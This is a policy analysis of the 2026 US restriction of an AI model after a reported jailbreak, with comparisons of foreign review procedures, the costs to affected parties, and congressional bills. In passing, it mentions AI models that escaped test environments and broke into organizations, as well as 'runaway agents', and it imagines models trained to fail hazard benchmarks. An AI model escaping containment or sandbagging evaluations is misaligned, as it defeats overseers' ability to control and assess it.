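The assessment is detailed, but it mostly covers what a chatbot tells Chinese users. It would do little about the hacking abilities that led to the American restrictions, especially in open-weight models. The filing rules apply to services in mainland China, so as written they do not stop a company such as Moonshot AI from publishing weights that people abroad can download and run.

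### The June jailbreak under other governments' rules

If the Australian government had been worried about the jailbreak described in Amazon's report on Fable 5, the home affairs secretary could have barred federal agencies from using the model that same night. The ban would have done little for security, because hackers could still have used the model on computers outside the government. Australia was able to act quickly against DeepSeek partly because its procedure gives the supplier no hearing and affects only the government's own systems.

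The Commission's powers had not yet taken effect in June, but if it received an identical report today, it could choose between procedures. Under the ordinary one, Anthropic would have at least 10 working days to respond. Counted from June 12, that minimum period would have ended on June 26, the day Lutnick readmitted the first organizations to Mythos 5. The 21 days for answering a proposed fine would have run until July 3, by which time Fable 5 was back on sale. The ordinary European procedure could therefore take longer than the whole American episode, even if the Commission acted without error or delay.

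The emergency route could be much faster, but the Commission would first need an apparent infringement. It would struggle to find one in a jailbreak alone, since every developer's safeguards have some weaknesses. The Commission would have to show that Anthropic's precautions fell short of what the Act requires. That would take a comparison with other models, which Anthropic carried out and published only after it had withdrawn Fable 5.

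A European withdrawal would also cover only the European market. Anthropic could keep serving customers elsewhere, and an attacker in the EU might reach the model through a server outside it. The US government could shut off Fable 5 everywhere because Anthropic is an American company. For the same reason, a European recall of an American model would be partly a diplomatic decision, with a risk of retaliation. The AI Act does not specify how the Commission should weigh that risk.

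The European Commission has yet to make that decision under pressure, and no court has interpreted "necessary and appropriate" in a dispute over a recalled model. It is also not known whether, after a credible report of a dangerous jailbreak, the Commission's 36 people could reproduce the result, identify an infringement and write down their reasons over a weekend. China's rules have not had a comparable public test either.

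## Who bears the costs of a restriction

Most of the costs of the 2026 restrictions fell on people who took no part in the talks between the government and the developers. Few of them have quantified their losses. The best evidence comes from some of Anthropic's financial figures and from sworn statements by people who had reasons to stress the harm.

### Customers

The most detailed account by a customer comes from the head of Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order. Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, swore that he learned of the order when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of a job. Two of Legion's engineers were using the model at the time, and he had four large projects under way. Legion went without Fable 5 for 18 days. Rothrock says Legion tunes its prompts, tests and legal rules to each model it adopts, so changing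 models during development sets the work back by weeks.

Legion's delay is a narrower loss than the "existential" harm the company described in its lawsuit. Rothrock writes that the order would have taken Legion's product offline if the company had already launched one that depended on Fable 5, so lawyers who used Legion's software seem to have kept their service. He gives no dollar figure for the delay. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available.

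The shutdown has had a longer effect on Legion's planning. Rothrock has had to consider assigning part of a very small engineering team to work on backups, such as other companies' models or models that run on Legion's own hardware. He can't tell whether this would be prudent or wasteful without knowing what might trigger another shutdown. His customers use the software to meet court deadlines, and he can't answer them when they ask whether the government could switch it off overnight.

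Other business customers had similar work to do. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on AI use based on users' nationality. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* noted that the models returned with different safeguards, so developers who had just adapted to losing Fable 5 had to adapt again.

Individual subscribers got some compensation, all of it from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, the company had planned to include the model in paid plans at no extra cost for 14 days, through June 22. Subscribers had access for about four of those days. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) relays a report that people who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14 could get a partial refund if they canceled by June 20.

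When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for seven more days, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly limit. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out that this was less than the original offer. Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic extended the period to July 12 after complaints. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* gives a final date of July 19, followed by free credits for some subscribers. Subscribers ended up with more days than they had lost, but their use of the model was capped.

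These offers did nothing for the engineering time that Legion lost, and Rothrock mentions no payment from anyone.

### Foreign nationals and allied countries

If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, foreigners would have borne nearly all the burden of Lutnick's order. A Brazilian doctoral student in Boston would have lost Fable 5 while an American at the next desk kept it. The restriction might also have lasted longer, since American customers and security executives would have had less reason to complain.

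Citizenship began to matter in practice when the government eased the order. On June 26, Lutnick exempted foreign employees of the organizations on his list, so an Indian engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its security partners abroad, so an Indian engineer doing the same job at a foreign company had to wait.

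Foreign workers could also lose future jobs. All of Legion's software developers except Rothrock live in Canada. He says he is making staffing decisions without knowing whether the government's unpublished review framework allows restrictions by nationality. A cautious employer in his position might hire only Americans.

In Britain, the MP Alistair Carns complained on the evening of the order that "a foreign government" had switched off the world's most advanced AI model. CXM (2026) reports him saying that British researchers had been studying it, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. He named no hospital in that passage, and a hospital could hardly have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been released three days earlier. But his worry is reasonable, because Britain had no say in the decision and would have had none even if its hospitals had been using the model for a year.

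The order as written also barred the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who had tested Fable 5's safeguards, unless they were American.

An allied government that wants to protect itself has few good options. It can contract with a second American supplier, but the US government could restrict that one too. Fortune (2026) observed that China has its own models while Europe "has no real answer." The allied government could run an open-weight model on its own servers, where nobody can switch it off, but many of the best are Chinese. Staying with American models may still be the best choice, though the June order made it less comfortable.

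### Cyber defenders

On June 14, two days after the order, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The signers asked them to lift the controls and commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. The letter had more than 100 signers, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*), and nearly 150 by June 16 (Axios, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). They included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency (Fortune, 2026).

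The signers' two main arguments are in tension. They complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", but they also wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that many signers regularly used other models for security work. If other models were nearly as good, defenders lost little in the shutdown, just as attackers gained little from the jailbreak.

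The organizations that Anthropic had vetted for Mythos 5 probably lost more, because that version had fewer safeguards that hinder security work. Those on Lutnick's list waited two weeks, and the rest waited longer. Anthropic said on June 12 that the order did not affect its other models, so these organizations could presumably keep using the earlier Mythos. The harm to them is the flaws they found late, or never found, because they lacked the newer model. Those flaws are almost impossible to count, because nobody knows what they would have found with it.

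Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting advanced AI creates "a massive imbalance" because policy restricts defenders but not attackers. This is only partly true of the June order, because attackers also lost Fable 5 when Anthropic turned it off, and both sides could use the same substitutes. The imbalance would be more serious if attackers had stolen the model's weights or had a comparable model of their own.

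Stamos was more worried about the precedent. He told Axios that the government had established that "American models can't do defensive security research". Other specialists feared that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid punishment. Something like this happened to Fable 5, whose new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. But developers kept building models with these abilities. In July OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored close to Mythos 5 on a hacking benchmark.

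### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has given more figures for its losses than anyone else, but most concern the Pentagon's designation. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes court statements by Anthropic's executives, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports an estimate by the company's chief financial officer. Both articles date from March, before Judge Lin blocked most of the measures.

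| Loss to Anthropic | Status in March |
|---|---|
| A partner's multimillion-dollar annual contract, which went to a rival | Had already happened |
| More than $150 million a year in recurring revenue from the Pentagon | Expected immediately |
| Much or all of over $500 million in expected public-sector recurring revenue | Possible if defense contractors cut ties |
| Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars of total 2026 revenue | Estimated range |

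Part of the $150 million was revenue from contracts that Anthropic expected but did not yet have. The Pentagon gave some evidence of the actual loss in June, when it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. It made this claim during a public feud, and Fortune's report of it gave no dollar value for those workflows.

The cost of the June shutdown is harder to estimate because Anthropic was growing so fast. The company's revenue run rate, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $47 billion in May, according to The Next Web. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calculates that a reported target valuation of $2 trillion would be about 31 times July's annualized revenue, which implies a run rate of around $65 billion. The run rate therefore grew by more than a third from May to July, even though Anthropic's best model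 was offline for 18 days in between.

Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that two revenue readings can't isolate the effect of the suspension, and that revenue might have grown faster without it. But the company's overall growth outweighed any loss.

Many observers expected the restriction to hurt Anthropic's plan to go public, for which it had filed confidentially about a week before releasing Fable 5. Semafor wrote that it is hard to take a company worth nearly $1 trillion public when a key product isn't on the market. The forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of Anthropic's chance of listing by May 21, 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product, and that regulators would take time to review such an unusual warning.

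A contract on the trading platform Hyperliquid that tracks Anthropic's expected value fell 3.7% after the order, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. This was the only market price available, and with just $8.6 million in open positions, it reflects the opinion of a few traders. By fall, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for about twice its last private valuation of $965 billion, so the fears about its value had not come true.

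Anthropic had to warn investors in its October IPO filing about the risk of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) adds that the prospectus also lists the risks of lost revenue, disruption and damage to the company's reputation. Companies routinely warn about policy changes, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes, but the government had recently taken Anthropic's main product off the market, which few companies have experienced.

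Anthropic also committed staff time and computing power. It built a new filter, sent senior engineers to Washington, and promised to provide the government with research teams and a "significant compute allocation". It has not put a dollar figure on any of this.

The review framework may also slow work inside every developer it covers. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites press reports that during the 30-day government review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs each use, and the developer's own employees have restricted access to it. A developer that normally gives a new model to its engineers first would lose up to a month of their work with it.

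OpenAI lost 13 days of general sales because of the GPT-5.6 request and has not said how much revenue that represented. In mid-June, Fortune speculated that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. Ten days later, OpenAI launched the model under the limits officials had requested. By accepting those limits at launch, it avoided having to withdraw a product that customers had already built on.

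### Companies outside the framework

In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of the August talks where they previewed the text. Large developers could therefore start preparing for rules that smaller ones had to guess at.

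Open-source developers mostly face uncertainty. The framework reportedly leaves them out for now, but the administration has considered including them. A small laboratory planning a release for next spring can't tell what the framework would require of it by then, or whether it could afford to comply.

Companies that build on other people's models have a more immediate problem. Rothrock understands from press reports that around 100 approved organizations get new models before the public. Legion doesn't know whether its competitors are among them, and it has no way to apply for early access. A rival that gets a better model a month early could finish a feature that Legion has not been able to start.

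In Protect Democracy's lawsuit, Tom Chavez, a founder of the startup studio super{set}, made the case for investors. Chavez (2026) argues in *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* that secret rules favor established companies because young startups have no government-relations departments. He built earlier companies under strict privacy laws and says he could plan around those laws because he could read them. His firm now has a product that sends each task to the most suitable frontier model, and he says the secrecy severely impedes this work.

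Griff Bohm of Juniper Ventures, whose declaration Protect Democracy quotes, invests in companies that test AI systems and certify them as safe. These companies want to build tests that match the government's, but the requirements are secret. If they guess wrong, they lose a development cycle when the real requirements come out. The secrecy therefore holds back private companies that could help with security, which the policy is meant to improve.

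Chavez and Bohm mostly predict harm. Chavez names no startup that failed to raise money, and his firm was about to finance two AI companies and create a third when he signed the declaration. Protect Democracy also chose its witnesses to support its case, though Rothrock and Chavez both swore that nobody had paid them. The witnesses' claim that they lack the information is easy to believe, but they offer little evidence of how much harm this has done.

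Chavez also compares these losses with those from President Trump's tariffs. He says companies could claim money back from the government after it rescinded the tariffs, while those harmed by the AI restrictions can't. Importers can show exactly what they paid in tariffs, but there is no record of what was lost when a startup was never founded, so even a generous government would struggle to decide what to pay.

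Some of the burden falls on public institutions. Josh Becker, a California state senator, was considering a bill on AI standards that might overlap with the federal framework, and he complained that the legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see." *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a similar problem for journalists. Hendrix, who edits the news site Tech Policy Press, wants to know whether officials have favored insiders or political donors in granting access. He doesn't allege that they have, but says reporters can't find out without the documents.

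### Whether Chinese competitors gained

Critics of the June order often said that it would help China. They argued that customers would abandon American models for Chinese ones, or that Chinese developers and hackers would keep improving while American defenders went without their best tools.

The defenders' letter said that Chinese models were "only months behind the best American models" and that the Chinese government probably had better private ones. The tests Anthropic published on June 30 partly support this, since China's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But the gap was still large for harder work. In July tests of a simulated attack on a corporate network, the newer Kimi K3 succeeded far less often than the best closed models. Losing Fable 5 for 18 days took away some of American defenders' lead, but it did not give Chinese developers anything new.

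Fortune's suggestion that foreign customers might drift toward homegrown models is an example of the first version. It appeared on June 16, four days after the shutdown, before anyone could have known what customers would do. One could test it by comparing the share of work going to Chinese models before the order, in late June, and after July 1. A rise in late June would be weak evidence of drift if customers went back afterwards.

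Anthropic was earning more in July than in May, so its revenue gives no evidence of a large defection by customers. Customers who lost Fable 5 could still buy Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so they did not need a Chinese replacement. Switching to another model from the same supplier is also much easier than changing suppliers.

Anthropic could still have had losses in particular countries that its total revenue does not show. The claim is also more plausible over several years. A bank in Singapore will not replace its AI supplier because of one outage, but it may pay for a Chinese backup and, after a second or third shutdown, might make the backup its main system. The June order alone was probably too short to have this effect.

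### The cost of leaving a model available

The future victims of a cyberattack are easy to overlook because, unlike customers who lose access, they don't know who they are and can't complain. Suppose a criminal gang uses a badly protected model to find and exploit an unknown flaw in software that 40 hospitals use to schedule operations. The hospitals have to rebuild their systems, and patients wait for surgery or travel elsewhere. Insurers cover part of the bill. The developer has collected the gang's subscription fees and may owe the hospitals nothing. A company in that position has too little reason to be careful, which is a good argument for letting a government intervene.

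In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in a letter that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks of this kind. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) notes that the warning followed incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into several organizations. Many of the signers sell AI or security products, so they stood to gain from the spending they called for. They also wanted defenders to have more access to capable models. The letter, which OpenAI published, asks AI companies to provide access, money and training to under-resourced operators of critical infrastructure.

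Whether a restriction is worth its cost depends heavily on what other models can do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shutdown costs those affected a total of $300 million and a major attack would cost the public $10 billion. The shutdown is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than three percentage points. A reduction that large is conceivable if only one model can carry out the attack. But if attackers can get the same help from eight other models, as Anthropic found for the exploit code in June, withdrawing one barely reduces the risk and the $300 million is mostly wasted.

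Crellin reports that the August warning's signers expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more common and sophisticated within months, as models around the world improved. If they are right, misuse will do more harm. But their forecast is weaker support for orders like the one in June, because withdrawing an American company's closed model does not stop attackers from using open models they have already downloaded.

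We can learn little from past attacks about the worst case that officials feared, in which criminals get a model as capable as Mythos 5 without its safeguards. Most past attacks relied on familiar failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital or water company would probably gain more protection against such attacks from installing patches on time than from any restriction on Fable 5.

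## The arguments over a published review procedure

The table below compares the American cases and the three foreign systems on the seven elements of a review procedure. The first three rows describe what US officials did, and the rest describe the rules as written.

| | Named decision-maker | Published standard | Evidence shown to the company | Notice and chance to fix | Deadline for a decision | Written reasons | Appeal |
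|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation | Yes | Yes | After the decision | After the decision | No | Yes | Court |
| June directive | Yes | Only a general one | Verbally | Hours, by telephone | No | No | Court, on narrow grounds |
| GPT-5.6 request | No | No | Unknown | Private talks | No | None published | No order to appeal |
| US review framework | For coverage only | Classified | If officials choose | Unknown | 30 days for one stage | Unknown | None in the order |
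| Australia's DeepSeek direction | Yes | Only a general one | No | No | No | Yes, briefly | None in the framework |
| EU withdrawal of a model | Yes | Only a general one | In full only for fines | Yes, afterwards if urgent | No | Yes | Court |
| China's filing system | Yes | Detailed, with discretion | Company runs its own tests | Yes, unless serious | No | Not required | Unclear |

No government in the table meets all seven criteria, and none has a firm deadline for its final decision. Even the European rules, which protect companies best overall, are vague about what would get a model recalled. Critics of the American approach therefore can't simply ask Congress to copy a foreign law.

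The June directive stands out because it affected so many people with so few protections. Lutnick's letter ended access to Fable 5 for every customer in the world, without a hearing. Australia gave DeepSeek no hearing either, but only federal agencies lost access to its chatbot.

American officials also left less for an outsider to examine each time. Hegseth signed a determination, Lutnick then sent a letter without reasons, and officials published no decision for GPT-5.6. In all three cases, the same officials who wanted the restriction heard the company's objections before it took effect.

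### The government's case

Officials have rarely defended their methods in public, so the case for acting quickly and privately comes mostly from scattered remarks and ordinary export control practice.

Their most obvious argument is speed. The White House heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak on a Thursday and acted the next day. A federal rule usually takes months, because the agency has to publish a draft, collect comments and answer them. The jailbreak also came ten days into the 60 days that President Trump had given his agencies to write the review framework, so officials had no finished rules to apply.

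Writing rules takes time, but once they exist, officials can use them the same day. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon act first and hear the supplier afterwards, and the European Commission has a similar emergency power. Officials who need to act quickly therefore have good reason to postpone a hearing, but little reason to go without a procedure. Speed is also a weaker justification now than in June, because the government has had a written framework since the summer.

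One official gave a more specific reason for haste. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. If a new model can find flaws in government networks, patching them first makes sense. But Anthropic could do nothing to meet this condition, which depended on the government's repairs. In the published parts of his later letters, Lutnick wrote about safeguards and trusted partners instead, so the public never learned whether the government had hardened its systems or dropped the requirement.

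The government can also point out that private letters are normal in export control. Commerce sent them to chip companies in 2022 and followed them with public rules. But it published no such rule after the June letter, even though that letter covered a product already in public use. Confidentiality also achieved little. Anthropic announced the order the same night, and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, as Harvard Law Review notes.

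Finally, the restrictions on public access were short. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. Because officials can restore a model they wrongly withdrew, while a hospital can't undo a week of canceled operations, a cautious official should sometimes restrict first. I expect most governments would reason this way about a model that really could take down a hospital network.

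Customers could not know in advance, however, that the restriction would be brief. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", so they had to plan for a long absence. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude has lasted since March. Short restrictions also tend to end before a judge can rule on them, as Legion LegalTech found, which leaves the government free to use the same legal theory again. The difference in harm between the two mistakes supports a temporary order, but that order can include an end date.

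### Secret tests and secret procedure

The government's best argument for secrecy is that a published test is easy to cheat. Suppose the NSA published the 200 hacking tasks it uses to decide which models count as covered frontier models. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail those tasks but keep its other hacking skills. A foreign intelligence service could also study the list to learn which weaknesses worry the NSA.

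This is a reason to hide the tasks, but much of the framework presumably concerns other things. A learner driver knows who will examine her, which skills she has to show, how many mistakes she can make and how to complain about the examiner. She doesn't know the route. The same division works fairly well for AI models:

| Information | Likely harm from publishing it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Developers could train models to fail them |
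| A working jailbreak | Attackers could use it until the developer fixes it |
| Names of a developer's first customers | Rivals would learn its business plans |
| The threshold for a covered model | Developers could aim just below it |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Small, though applicants might tailor their applications |
| Who decides, by when, and how to object | None that officials have explained |

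Whether to publish the threshold is a hard question because developers could aim just below it. If the NSA's benchmark measures danger well, a developer that does so has built a less dangerous model, which is what the government wants. Gaming does harm when the benchmark is a poor measure, and outsiders can't judge that while it is classified. The EU publishes its computing threshold and accepts that somebody may train a model just below it. A compromise would be to publish a general description of the threshold and tell each developer the details in confidence. But *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so the engineers who build a model may not be allowed to know what the government tests for.

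Critics have mostly accepted this division. Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmarks or the threshold in its records request. In the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials could answer all three questions without revealing any test tasks, although a complete list of covered models would roughly indicate where the threshold lies.

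### The critics' case

The simplest objection is that nobody can comply with an unknown standard. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation posted on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, goes further and says that the administration itself did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

The events of June support this argument well. According to Anthropic, the US government was among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If officials had a required standard in mind, they should have stated it then. After the order, they reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, and later a better filter and a way of grading jailbreaks instead.

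OpenAI got GPT-5.6 released within two weeks without a published standard, by talking to officials and making changes, which partly counters the argument that developers need one. The law also often relies on general standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care, when a technology is too new for exact numbers. But companies can usually look up how courts have applied a general standard, while a developer preparing a model in late 2026 has only press reports of other companies' negotiations to go on. A small developer may not even know whom to contact.

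Critics also argue that without a standard, the government may treat similar models differently. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that applying the same test to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Officials evidently did not apply Anthropic's version of the test across the industry, because they soon accepted the release of GPT-5.6 despite its universal jailbreaks.

That does not settle whether the government treated Anthropic unfairly. Two possible reasons for different treatment are that Mythos 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the one hacking benchmark that allows a direct comparison, and that OpenAI cooperated before its launch. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a general pattern of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Written reasons for each decision would let readers check whether differences between the models explain the differences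 in treatment.

This leads to suspicion of favoritism. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* imagines officials secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while a competitor in which his family had invested put its own on sale. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

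No published evidence shows that officials chose trusted partners for political reasons. The evidence of retaliation is stronger, but it comes from the Pentagon case. Judge Lin found there that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the designation it reviewed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank very critical of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

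A written procedure would not have prevented retaliation, because Hegseth announced his decision before his staff had done the paperwork, but it did give Lin documents to use against the Pentagon. In the June case, a written account of the risk would also have helped an honest official, as the best answer to people who suspected a grudge.

The last complaint is that mistakes go uncorrected. In the Pentagon case, Michael claimed that Anthropic could shut off a deployed model, then dropped the claim once the company had a chance to answer it. In June, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models became public only on the day the restriction ended. The government did correct course within three weeks, so private talks can work, but Anthropic was able to send senior engineers to Washington over a weekend. A customer that officials removed from OpenAI's list might never learn that there had been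 a mistake.

Secret review can also be too lenient, and this problem gets less attention because no company complains about it. If the NSA's benchmark misses a dangerous ability, outside researchers are unlikely to notice before the model is on sale.

### What the critics want instead

The critics agree that the government should publish its procedure, but they disagree about how much power it should have.

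Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. In its June 12 statement it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said it had held this view before the order, and it repeated it on the night the government took away its best product. The position also suits Anthropic's interests. A large developer can afford lawyers and testing staff, and hearings would have given Anthropic a better chance in June than a series of telephone calls did.

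The James Madison Institute, Turner Loesel's think tank, wants less government control. It argues that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, already evaluates models before release on a voluntary basis, and has done so for Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. It cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, which needs no new law, for developers to give CAISI models with new abilities a few weeks before releasing them. The institute mainly fears that a later administration will use any regulatory choke point as a political tool, however good its designers' intentions.

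Trump's executive order, as written, is fairly close to that proposal, so 2026 has been a test of it. But testing stays voluntary only if officials cannot punish a refusal, and Kessler told Congress that his bureau could. People who want a purely voluntary system therefore also need a law that limits export controls, which is more legislation than they usually ask for.

A third group wants mandatory rules. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation as ARI (2026), the signers ask for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. They mention the summer's runaway agents and whistleblowers' accounts more than the treatment of Anthropic. They object to a voluntary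 framework because a developer can leave it.

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is closer to this group. It argues that the executive order rules out a mandatory system but builds part of what one would need, a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

Some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Others object to the restrictions themselves, whatever the procedure. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A published procedure would only partly answer that worry, because even clear rules could hold a model back for 30 days.

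### What Commerce could do without Congress

Commerce already has a public way to control new technology quickly. It can temporarily classify an item as 0Y521 if the item is not on the export control list but the government thinks it should be restricted. Commerce needs the agreement of the Defense and State departments, and it publishes the classification in the Federal Register. The classification lapses after a year unless Commerce extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

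In January 2020, Commerce used this category for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images automatically. The rule described the software by what it did, so it applied to every company that exported it. It required a license for exports to every country except Canada. The June letter, by contrast, named one company and applied the same restrictions to Canadian and Russian programmers.

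To use 0Y521 for AI, Commerce would have to describe the models it wanted to control, perhaps by their performance on a hacking test. That description would be a published standard, and it would also cover a rival's equally capable model. Commerce could still send a private letter on the first day and publish the classification a few weeks later.

The category would not settle whether typing a question into a chatbot is an export, and it would not give the government power over American users. According to Harvard Law Review, this administration was unlikely to list the models, having abandoned the Biden-era plan to put model weights on the control list.

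Commerce could also write ordinary rules and ask for public comment. The law does not require comment on most export controls, but it does not forbid it. In an emergency, an agency can put a rule into effect at once and take comments afterwards. Comments would have been useful in June, when security specialists pointed out that a filter strong enough to stop the jailbreak would also stop people from repairing their own code.

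Commerce can't use regulations to give itself powers that Congress hasn't granted. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits for AI models without plausible backing in a statute. The June directive counts somewhat against that prediction, because Commerce imposed a license requirement and withdrew it before any court ruled. The prediction is more convincing for a permanent system, which would last long enough for someone to win a case against it.

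A licensing system for published weights might also need free-speech safeguards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends including them even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. A well-known model in American law is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to decide within a short fixed period, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt court decision. Those conditions cover several elements that officials left out in June.

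### The bills before Congress

Most laws on frontier AI impose duties on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international laws and finds four common requirements for developers: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A review procedure mostly creates duties for the government, and until summer 2026 few American legislators had tried to write one.

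The most detailed attempt is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors. Obernolte and one of the cosponsors, Scott Franklin, had signed the June letter asking Lutnick for an explanation. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A new under secretary of commerce would write most of the rules after public comment, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency.

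The act would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how they manage catastrophic risks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis published through the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies are that large. The organizations would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licenses if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

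An earlier and much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, contained a similar scheme. LawAI explains that the draft would have let CAISI set up the audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that each violation would have cost a developer $1 million, and that the industry objected to the audits and to the data developers would have to share.

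On June 12, there was no comparison with other models from anyone but Anthropic. Independent testers could have supplied one, though they could hardly have finished it by that afternoon. They would also reduce the work of a government that has lost many of its own experts. The Brennan Center reports that the federal cybersecurity agency, one of the three agencies in charge of Trump's framework, has lost a third of its staff. But the testers would not decide whether a model stays on sale, and the FRONTIER Act exempts the assessment reports they send to the government from public-records requests.

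Ted Lieu, another signer of the letter to Lutnick, introduced a competing bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. His bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). It would also let the government restrict a risky model without shutting it down (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The two bills conflict as written, because the FRONTIER Act makes the commerce secretary's emergency power the only one of its kind.

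A narrower House bill, Nate Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, defines the models it covers by their abilities, according to *The Once and Future Fable 5*. Abilities are harder to measure than computing power, but they are closer to what worried officials in June.

Senate Republican leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, first reported the plan, which would also make companies responsible for designing safe products. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce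 secretary would be able to request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would not have covered Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, which officials restricted because of hacking.

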